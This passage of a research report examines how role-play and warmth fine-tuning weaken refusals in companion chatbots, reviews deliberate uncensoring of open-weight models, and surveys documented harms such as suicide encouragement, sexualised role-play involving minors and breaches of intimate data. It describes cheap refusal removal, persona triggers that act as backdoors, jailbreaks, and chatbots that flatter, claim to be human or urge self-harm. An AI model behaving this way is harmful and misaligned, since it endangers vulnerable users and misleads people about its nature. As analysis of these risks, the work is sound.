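The selection rule may matter less than the penalty. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen samples, LLaMA-3's refusal rate was still 87.25%. About two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from keeping the model close to its source on some samples, regardless of which ones. They also tried ROSE, an existing method that adjusts each token choice as the model runs, which restored refusals to 97.71% but gave up more than half of the improvement in role-play.

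SaRFT has no published results on models above 9 billion parameters. It also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it, unlike a defence that the original developer builds in before release. A careful companion company could adopt it, but a hobbyist who finds refusals annoying has no reason to.

### Is the role to blame?

Fine-tuning on harmless material with no characters in it can weaken refusals too. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on harmless data, including medical questions and information about Singapore. They used "role-play" to mean only an instruction to answer as a medical professional or a tourist guide. They counted the unsafe answers each model gave to 5,000 harmful questions.

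| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44% | 16.00% | 4.12% |
| Medical answers, no role | 13.92% | 40.32% | 13.44% |
| Medical answers, with role | 15.34% | 41.16% | 11.12% |
| Singapore answers that mention being an AI, no role | 3.06% | 24.00% | 4.34% |
| Singapore answers without those mentions, no role | 39.32% | 37.98% | 5.78% |
| Singapore answers without those mentions, with role | 64.22% | 32.80% | 6.36% |

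Most of the safety loss from fine-tuning on the medical data occurred without any role. Adding the role made Llama-3 and Mistral slightly less safe and Qwen2 slightly safer. With the Singapore data, the role raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers from 39.32% to 64.22% but lowered Mistral's. Roles had a larger effect on Llama-3 when the questions included jailbreaks. After medical training, its rate of unsafe answers to these questions was 77.30% without the role and 95.82% with it.

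Phrases such as "as an AI language model" had an even larger effect. Thousands of the Singapore answers contained them because GPT-4 had written the dataset. When Li and colleagues deleted these phrases, Llama-3's unsafe answers rose from 3.06% to 39.32%. The researchers suggest that such phrases reinforce the identity the model acquired in safety training. If so, companion data is poorly suited to preserving refusals, since a convincing Juno never mentions being a language model. The role prompt in Zhao and colleagues' study even tells the model to hide that it is one. Li and colleagues did not train any fictional characters, though, so applying their finding to companions is an inference.

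The format of the answers also mattered. Rewriting the medical answers as itemised lists, without changing their meaning, cut Llama-3's unsafe answers from 15.34% to 4.50%. This is of little use to Juno's maker, because few people want a girlfriend persona that replies in lists.

Character training can also change behaviour well outside the subject of the training data. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer user questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a "hallucinating" assistant, one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen on the answers. Each model also showed its character on subjects its training data had not covered. The evil models scored far higher for malicious intent than models trained on merely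 incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. The evil models' general knowledge stayed almost unchanged.

Su and colleagues then sent the models 100 malicious requests framed to suit the character. The source models produced usable harmful material in 0–1% of cases, and the character-trained models did so in 45–81%. The sycophantic models had the lowest rates of the character-trained group (56% for Llama and 45% for Qwen). Even these rates are worrying, because sycophancy is the trait closest to what a companion developer might encourage.

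In another experiment, each model learned to adopt its character only when the prompt contained a set phrase. Without the phrase, the models refused 92–97% of malicious requests, which would look reassuring in a safety report. With the phrase and a suitable framing, they produced usable harmful material in 44–95% of cases. Hobbyists have no obvious reason to add such a trigger, but many role-play fine-tunes need a character card to work properly, and a tester who leaves the card out may never see the behaviour that users get.

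Su and colleagues chose extreme characters, so their results don't show that every persona is dangerous. Some of the milder characters that Maiya and colleagues trained still refused a harmful request. The character's traits and the way its maker writes the training data probably matter more than whether the model plays a character at all.

### Deliberate removal

Some makers remove refusals on purpose, which is neither expensive nor especially difficult. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites one team that stripped most protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused. Most users of uncensored models do none of this work because they can download a finished model.

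To find altered models, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words that usually indicate missing safeguards. Filtering the results left 8,608 entries. One search term was "roleplay", so the collection probably includes role-play fine-tunes whose makers never meant to weaken refusals. A script then ranked candidates by size and recency across the main model families and selected 20 that could run on a user's own hardware. For comparison, Sokhansanj chose five unaltered models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

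Sokhansanj gave all 25 models the same 50 prompts, nearly all of them plain requests with no jailbreak attempt, and avoided AdvBench because makers of uncensored models might have used it in training. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own labels on 99.3% of a sample of 300. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance.

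The gap of about 61 points is too large to dismiss, but it is only a rough estimate of what removal does to any one model, because most of the altered models were tested without their originals. One of the five unaltered models, from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the prompts, which raised its group's average. Many of the prompts also concern Chinese political rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Most companion users would not consider it a safety failure if a model complied with those.

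The altered models lost little basic fluency. Errors made up 0.6% of their responses and nonsense another 2.6%, while the unaltered models produced neither. These figures come from answers to unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether a model can still write well or keep track of a long conversation.

Deliberately removing a model's safety training generally weakens it much more than role-play fine-tuning does by accident. The average character in Zhao and colleagues' study still refused three-quarters of harmful instructions, while Sokhansanj's altered models answered four-fifths of the harmful instructions they received. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is approximate. Still, nobody had tried to uncensor the Freddy Krueger model, yet it refused only 23.50% of harmful instructions, which made it about as compliant as a typical uncensored model.

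### What refusal rates leave out

A refusal rate measures how often a model turns down harmful requests. That matters for a companion, but many of the conversations people worry about contain no such request. A user may say that his friends are better off without him, or that he has stopped taking his medication because Juno makes him feel well. Refusing to discuss either would count as a success on many tests but could leave the user worse off.

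The scoring can also overcount compliance. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged whether an answer explicitly rejected the question, so Gaston's joke about bleach would probably count as compliance, as would a vague, harmless answer. Su and colleagues avoided this problem in their jailbreak tests by counting only usable harmful material.

Most companions are warm, and warmth can make a model less reliable without affecting its refusals. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned four open-weight models and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations, and tested the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories.

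The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one illustration, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. In a more dangerous example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, a warm model is equivocal about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack.

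On AdvBench, the warm and original models refused at similar rates, so a developer who checked only refusals would have seen no change. The training data may explain why the warm models kept refusing. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including refusals, partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. In Zhao and colleagues' study, adding a few safety examples to the role-play data also helped LLaMA-3, raising its AdvBench refusal rate from 76.40% to 84.12%, but it slightly lowered Gemma's.

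Two further experiments support the view that warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the resulting models made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. When they asked models to be warm through a system prompt instead of training, accuracy often fell too, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. A Juno persona created only with a prompt may therefore have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

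The study used factual questions because they have clear right answers. Its warm models were still AI assistants, just friendlier ones, rather than characters with a history and a romantic interest in the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that intimate training data might make the problem worse, but also that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice.

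Agreement can also do harm when no factual question is involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that flattering AI makes people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. A companion that always takes the user's side in a quarrel could have this effect and still refuse every instruction in AdvBench.

Some of this behaviour is already present before fine-tuning. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, found that every general-purpose model it tested often encouraged attachment. The models also set fewer boundaries as the user became more vulnerable. Preserving the source model's behaviour perfectly, as SaRFT is meant to do on risky samples, would preserve this weakness too.

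### Tests with simulated users in distress

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika in longer conversations with simulated users from high-risk groups. Replika's replies expressed mostly curiosity and care, but they frequently mirrored or normalised self-harm, disordered eating and violent fantasies, so a kind tone is poor evidence that a reply is safe.

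*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports tests of Replika and three Character.AI personas (a bully, a friend and a therapist) with simulated users in a suicidal crisis. The researchers counted "red flags", their term for specific kinds of harmful response, and classed a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five. Depending on the user and the companion, 30–100% of conversations reached that level when the user was having suicidal thoughts, and 70–100% did when the user was planning suicide. Each combination was tested in only ten conversations, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

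The friend and therapist personas were not reliably safer than the bully. When the simulated user was a young man or an elderly widow who was planning suicide, all four companions reached the high-intensity level in every conversation. General-purpose chatbots also produced red flags, averaging 6.8 per conversation for the widow when she was having suicidal thoughts and 2.5 for the young man. The companions' averages ranged from 6.0 to 33.4. The red-flag count does not directly measure whether a companion recognised the crisis or offered adequate support.

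Neither study shows that role-play fine-tuning was responsible. Replika and Character.AI differ from general-purpose chatbots in their prompts and filters as well as their models, and outsiders can't test these parts separately. An experiment could settle the matter by having the same simulated users talk to one source model before and after role-play training.

*CompanionBench* comes somewhat closer, because it compares many models under the same conditions. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between 28 AI agents and a simulated user, a model they had trained on real people's messages to companions. Each simulated user has private worries, which it reveals only if the agent earns its trust, and it withdraws if the agent lectures, judges or rushes it. Three AI judges from different companies also scored each agent on ten abilities, including recognising emotion, directing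 a user in crisis to help, and challenging a user tactfully.

Role-play agents ranked near the bottom. The most common failure across all the agents was surface warmth in place of real support. Liu and colleagues give the example of a woman who is terrified of her coming wedding. The warmest of three sample replies calls her "sweetheart", tells her the feeling is normal and predicts that the couple will be very happy, and she closes up. She says more after a reply that takes her fear of losing control of her life seriously.

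These rankings come from simulated users and AI judges, and they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the role-play agents may also have started from weaker models. Still, they suggest that being good at staying in character doesn't make a model good at supporting someone. A benchmark that rewards immersion, like the one MiniMax built for its role-play model, could therefore give a high score to a model that does badly with a distressed user.

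Dependence is even harder to test because it develops over repeated use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and stresses that seeking comfort from an AI is not in itself a problem. The concern is patterns, such as a companion that repeatedly encourages a user to withdraw from other people and never suggests anything else. Each of those replies might pass a safety check on its own. For example, Juno could tell her listener every night that she understands him better than his friends do, and tests of single replies would miss the cumulative effect.

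## Which harms have been documented, and which models were involved?

Tests with simulated users can show what a companion might write to someone in distress, but evidence of harm to real people comes from bereaved families, lawsuits, journalists, security researchers and leaked databases. That evidence covers four main kinds of harm: sexual content involving minors, encouragement of self-harm, emotional dependence, and exposure of intimate data. Most of the best-known cases involve commercial services that trained their own models or never named the ones they used. Two cases clearly involve derivatives of open-weight models, but neither shows that a fine-tune removed a protection that would have prevented the harm.

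### A death after conversations on Chai

A Belgian man in his thirties, a father of two, died by suicide in early 2023 after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a persona on the companion app Chai. He had become very anxious about climate change. His widow found the chat history and showed it to the newspaper La Libre, which kept the family anonymous. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning and did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) adds that Eliza feigned love and jealousy and told him that his wife and children were dead.

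The widow believes her husband would still be alive without the chatbot, Eliza, and the psychiatrist who treated him agrees. The psychiatrist's opinion carries some weight because it draws on knowing the patient. But the widow had been worried about his mental state before the conversations began, and a single case can't show what would have happened without Eliza. The logs support the narrower claim that a vulnerable man confided in the chatbot and it reinforced his fears.

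Unusually, Chai's founders named their source model, GPT-J, which is also the model behind Pygmalion. They fine-tuned it several times, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. Co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, GPT-J's developer, because making the model "more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. GPT-J had no safety training for Chai to remove. If fine-tuning contributed to the death, it probably did so by making Eliza more emotionally intense.

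Chai was in the best position to intervene. After the death, it began showing a crisis message under conversations about suicide, but the updated app still gave dangerous information on request when Vice tested it. In March 2026, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that Chai did not direct users to crisis support when it detected self-harm in their messages.

### Role-play servers that anyone could read

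The clearest evidence about community fine-tunes came from a search for security mistakes. Llama.cpp, free software for running open-weight models, can work as a server that other computers connect to. It has a debugging page that shows the prompts the model is processing, and strangers can read them if the operator leaves that page open to the internet.

The security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 exposed llama.cpp servers in March 2025, of which 117 revealed their prompts. Fifty of these had last received a standard test question about physics, and 44 had no recorded prompt. Three were running long erotic role-plays, each on a different model: Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b. Hobbyists made all three models by fine-tuning or merging earlier open-weight models.

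Two of the three servers were busy, so UpGuard copied their prompts once a minute for 24 hours. After removing duplicates, it had 952 messages from 108 scenarios. Five scenarios (4.6%) contained sexual content about fictional children aged 7 to 12. The share of users or messages could be quite different. The scenario count is approximate because UpGuard told scenarios apart by the first 100 characters of each message. UpGuard does not say which two models were on the busy servers.

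The findings are good evidence that people use hobbyist derivatives to produce this material. They don't show that the role-play led anyone to abuse a child, or that the fine-tuning made the role-play possible. UpGuard read the prompts but sent none of its own, so it didn't test whether the source models would have refused.

The servers' operators could have stopped the role-play, but nobody knows who they were. In WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), UpGuard's research director, Greg Pollock, said he could not connect the data to any website and that individuals were more likely to be responsible than companies. The prompts contained no usernames. Some characters also seemed to have come from companion sites where users upload their own, so a character's writer, the server's operator and the person chatting may have been three different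 people.

The same discovery is a warning for people who run models themselves for privacy, because anyone on the internet could have read these conversations as they happened. Many more exposed servers run Ollama, a program similar to llama.cpp. UpGuard counted about 20,000 of them, though strangers can't read prompts from those as easily.

### Deaths involving companies' own models

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machines Like Us, summarises her claim that Sewell developed a "harmful dependency" on a chatbot that lacked safeguards. The suit also described some of the exchanges as grooming and sexual abuse.

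Character.AI still trained its own models at the time, so the model involved was not a fine-tune of another developer's open-weight model. Garcia named Google as a defendant partly because, she alleged, Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there.

*An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) reports that the suit claims the character encouraged the boy to take his life, while the company pointed out that their final exchange did not mention suicide. Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, answered that people can convey the idea without using the word. A safety filter that searches for particular words would miss such messages.

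No court decided who was right. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's free-speech argument for dismissing the case, Futurism reported, which allowed the claims to proceed but did not test them. Character.AI settled several suits over self-harm and suicide in January 2026. Settlements often reflect the cost and risk of a trial, so these are not findings that the chatbots caused the deaths. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued, calling the service an "uncontrolled experiment" on the state's children in a complaint quoted by Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*.

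Journalists' tests provide separate evidence that the company's safeguards were weak. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests that found many characters devoted to suicide shortly after Garcia sued. Some claimed expertise in suicide prevention but romanticised suicide in role-play, and one discouraged the tester from contacting a crisis line. These tests don't establish what Sewell read, but the company controlled the model, the filters and the list of available characters, and could have changed all three.

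Two other deaths involved personas on large companies' products. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry, which her parents learned only months later. Her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. The persona may have made it easier for her to hide her condition from people who could have helped, but it may also have been the only place she felt able to talk about it. A persona on a closed model can become a confidant like this without anyone fine-tuning an open model.

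In the other case, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive impairments, left his New Jersey home in March 2025 to visit someone he had met online and believed to be a young woman. A Reuters investigation, recounted in the law journal article *Stealing Hearts* (2026), found that the "woman" was one of Meta's chatbots. He died before returning home. Meta ran both the persona and the app, so it could make the companion safer without relying on anyone else.

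### Character cards that work with any model

In *Character Flaws*, Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, looked at characters instead of models. It searched five popular sites (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for harmful personas active on 31 January 2025 and found more than 10,000 that sexualised minors.

Nearly all of the underage personas Graphika counted were on Chub. It found 7,140 chatbots there with labels for sexualised underage girls and about 4,000 with other labels for underage characters, but only a little over 100 personas on the other four sites combined. The two Chub groups may overlap. These counts probably exaggerate Chub's share, because makers have more reason to disguise a character on a site that deletes such material. Graphika's analysts didn't talk to the personas, so the count measures what makers offered. Chat counters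 on the examples Graphika pictured ranged from about 20,000 to 4.5 million, which suggests heavy use, but the number of people who used them is unknown.

Some character cards advertised that they worked with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One listed GPT-4, Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and Goliath, a hobbyist merge. A character's chat counter does not separate chats by model.

Graphika also found personas that encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, some by sympathising and others by insulting the user. The communities that shared them mostly discussed Character.AI. Graphika's analysts tested some of these personas and received harmful encouragement. They also easily got similar replies from general-purpose chatbots, so a model did not need special training to produce them. Personas promoting hatred or violent extremism were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any site.

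Sites that host character cards could remove them, and the companies behind closed models could refuse the requests or close the accounts, but the original developers of open-weight models have no such accounts to close.

### Nomi and the problem of unnamed models

In January 2025, a companion on Nomi encouraged Al Nowatzki to kill himself and gave him instructions. Nowatzki, a podcaster who tests chatbots, had been talking to it for five months. He was not suicidal. He had set up a story in which the companion died and communicated from the afterlife, and had steered the conversation towards suicide to find out whether the companion would stop.

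Nowatzki then tried a new companion with default settings and no elaborate story. It suggested methods within six prompts of his mentioning suicidal thoughts. He had also turned on a feature that let the companion send messages unprompted, and the next day he found two that encouraged him to go ahead. This test is more informative than the first because it removed the most obvious explanation, that a strange story may have confused the model. Guo also reviewed the platform's Discord server and found other users' complaints about suicide going back to 2023.

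Nowatzki asked Nomi's developer, Glimpse AI, to end such conversations or at least attach a crisis line number. A support worker replied that the company did not want to "censor" its AI. Glimpse AI later told Guo that blocking every sensitive conversation could also do harm, and that malicious users could get around the companion's good intentions. The concern about blocking is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the companion sent encouragement unprompted.

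A second investigation, The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025), tested more extreme requests. A researcher created a companion with a stated age of 16 and turned on the explicit role-play setting. In less than 90 minutes, the companion agreed to be younger, produced sexual abuse content, encouraged suicide and helped plan violence. Glimpse AI called this a bad-faith jailbreak and complained that it hadn't received the evidence. The editors had sent a detailed summary but no transcript. The test shows that the service had no effective limit even for a request that no adult service should accept, but it provides little evidence of what ordinary users encounter, because the researcher asked for an underage character in explicit mode.

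These investigations document dangerous behaviour but no injury to a user. Nomi might have used an open-weight derivative, a model of its own or several models together, but neither article identifies which. Glimpse AI could have intervened in every case because it controlled the service, whichever model it used.

### Exposure of intimate data

The largest documented leak came from Muah.ai, which offered "uncensored" companions for sexual role-play. *Muah.AI Data Breach*, an entry on the breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned, records 1.9 million email addresses and a set of image-generation prompts exposed in September 2024. Many of the prompts described child exploitation.

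Kotaku Australia's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* summarises 404 Media's report that users had tried to set up similar role-play in text, with chatbots that would act as children, but it is unclear how often this worked. The breach is therefore strong evidence of what some users wanted, but weaker evidence of what the chatbots wrote. The image prompts went to an image generator, so they don't show how a language model had been fine-tuned.

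People whose details leaked also risked being identified or extorted. The 404 Media reporter wrote on the site's staff blog that an unusual number of readers had asked for the data or wanted to know whether particular people were in it. Deccan Herald repeated a claim from a single social media account that criminals were already using the breach for extortion.

A smaller breach in April 2026 exposed more than 100,000 users of MyLovely.AI, another adult companion site. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* reports that many of the prompts were linked to user IDs. According to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*, the data also contained links to the generated images and a small number of Discord and X usernames. In both breaches, the service could have reduced the damage by storing less data or by separating prompts from identities, whereas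 safety training in the source model would not have helped.

Companies can also legally transfer intimate conversations in a sale. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts above $50 million and emphasises development costs. The lawsuits probably contributed to the failure but don't fully explain it.

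The company divided the sale in two. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) reports that this gave Disney no access to user data. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million for a package that included the app, the models and users' chats. Its offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

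Forty-two attorneys general objected. They counted more than 21 million US accounts in the data, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs as the successful bidder for the platform and its models, at more than $32 million, and Disney as the winner of the licence.

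Old chats can be valuable for training models as well as for advertising. Pygmalion's training data included Character.AI chats, though the users had chosen to share them.

### Dependence, loneliness and possible benefits

Individual tragedies don't show how common harm is, or how many users would be worse off without a companion. In studies of larger groups, heavy users tend to be lonelier, but short conversations with a companion can make people feel less lonely.

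In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published studies of how people use ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe*, most people did not form emotional relationships with it, but in a subset of users, heavy use correlated with loneliness, less socialising and emotional dependence.

One of these studies was a four-week trial that randomly assigned nearly 1,000 participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. It did not assign how much each person used ChatGPT, so the link it found between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. ChatGPT is also a closed general-purpose product, and a romantic companion could have larger effects in either direction.

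*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments that found a benefit. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Over a week, participants also felt less lonely after their conversations. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of existing users, but a week is too short to detect dependence that develops over months. Users could also feel better after each conversation while gradually seeing fewer people.

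Surveys show that many young people use companions for more than entertainment. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 8% had used an AI companion, equivalent to roughly 200,000 children nationally. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that 33% of teenage users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. This figure doesn't show whether companions are replacing friends and parents or whether teenagers are raising things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

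Companies often cite grateful users. Glimpse AI told The Conversation that several people had credited Nomi with saving their lives. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but people who stopped using the app or were harmed by it are less likely to write to the company.

Some design choices could plausibly increase attachment. In November 2026 Phillips asked characters on several services whether they were human. Some on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid insisted they were, while Pi, a more conventional assistant, said it was an AI. A handful of conversations can't establish how common this is. A fictional time traveller who claims to be human may not fool most users, but might fool a lonely user who asks sincerely.

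Changing or removing a companion can hurt people who depend on it, as the reaction to Replika's 2023 filter showed. In October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close unless someone made an acceptable offer to keep it running. A service that corrects a dangerous companion may therefore have to help users through the change.

### Did fine-tuning an open model cause the harm?

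To blame the fine-tuning of an open-weight model for harm to a user, someone would have to show that the companion caused the harm, that it ran on such a model, and that the fine-tuned version behaved worse than its source would have in the same conversation. To claim that fine-tuning removed a safeguard, they would also have to show that the source model had it.

| Case | Open-weight derivative? | Safety training to lose? | Comparison with the source model? |
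|---|---|---|---|
| Death after using Chai | Yes, from GPT-J | No | None |
| Exposed role-play servers | Yes, three different models | Yes, in at least one | None |
| Sewell Setzer's death | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| ChatGPT therapist persona | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Cards that Graphika found | Depends on the user's choice | Depends on the model | None |
| Nomi tests | Unknown | Unknown | None |
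| Muah.ai breach | Unknown | Unknown | None |

At least one of the models, L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b, has a name that refers to Llama 3.3, a chat model that Meta released with safety training. Role-play fine-tuning usually lowers refusal rates, so it could have made the sexual content easier to produce, but the evidence does not show that it did. A character card with a jailbreak might have got the same content out of the original model.

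Fine-tuning can also create a risk without removing a safeguard, as Chai may have done by making its model more emotional. A fine-tuned model could cause that kind of harm even if it still refused everything its original developer had trained it to refuse.

A better test would replay the conversation. Suppose Juno's listener saved a chat in which she encouraged him to hurt himself. An investigator would need the exact model file, the character card, the whole conversation, the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, and any active filter. They could then generate Juno's reply 100 times with the fine-tune and 100 times with the source model, using the same card and history.

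Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fine-tune gave a harmful reply 30 times and the source model 24 times. Fine-tuning would then account for about 6 of the 30, or a fifth, and the character card, the chat history and the source model's own weaknesses would explain the rest. If the source model gave a harmful reply only twice, fine-tuning would account for 28 of the 30. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell from a harmful transcript whether the fine-tune or the card was at fault.

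Even this test could underestimate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tune also wrote Juno's earlier messages. The source model might have sent the listener to a friend or a crisis line 50 messages earlier. A fairer comparison would start both models at the beginning of the conversation, but then the listener's replies would change too, and the investigator would have to guess them. The replay would also explain only Juno's message, not whether it caused him to act, which depends on his health, his circumstances and what else happened that day.

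Few real investigations could assemble the records. A commercial service may have logs that a court can order it to produce, and a family can sue the company. A person running Juno at home may have deleted the chat, replaced the model with a newer one or edited Juno's card every evening. The model's file name may not identify everything that was merged into it. Relatives might never find out that the companion existed, and they would have no company to ask for records.

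Public cases come disproportionately from commercial services, which have far more users. Guo cites 51 million downloads for Character.AI and 120,000 for Nomi. Counts of known deaths can't show whether a fine-tuned model run at home is safer or more dangerous per user than a commercial app, because nobody knows how many people use such models or what happens to them. The lack of documented deaths from private use is only weak evidence that it is safe, and doesn't suggest that hidden deaths have occurred.

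## Can the original developer make safeguards that survive fine-tuning?

The original developer can make some kinds of knowledge hard to put back into an open-weight model, but refusals are much easier to remove. The strongest recent results on durable safeguards concern medicine, biology, cheating and insecure code, not affection, flattery or sexual role-play. The developer can also use separate filters, licence terms and limited release, but these depend heavily on who runs the model.

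### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do with the larger one. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Further training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0%, with little loss of general ability.

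They then trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The training helped very little in cybersecurity. Because of these results, OpenAI judged the model to be below its danger threshold.

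OpenAI based its case for release on what the model couldn't do, because an attacker could remove its refusals. That argument doesn't work for companion personas, since any fluent chat model can already flirt, flatter and declare love. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

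OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving had no obvious effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

More thorough filtering can work much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model got the full dataset. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset. A less strict version used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep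 in the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions related to biological weapons, but about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

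Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. This is an advantage of filtering, because most hobbyists don't want to restore dangerous knowledge but might otherwise do it by accident.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The dangerous-biology dataset they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make.

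Dropping whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the token-filtered models did little better than guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

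Ordinary users would notice a loss like that, because the token-filtered model's answers to common health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness. Nobody proposes removing medicine from real products, but the experiment shows what is lost when a filtered subject also has good uses. A companion without medical knowledge might not warn a user that the pills and alcohol they mention are dangerous together.

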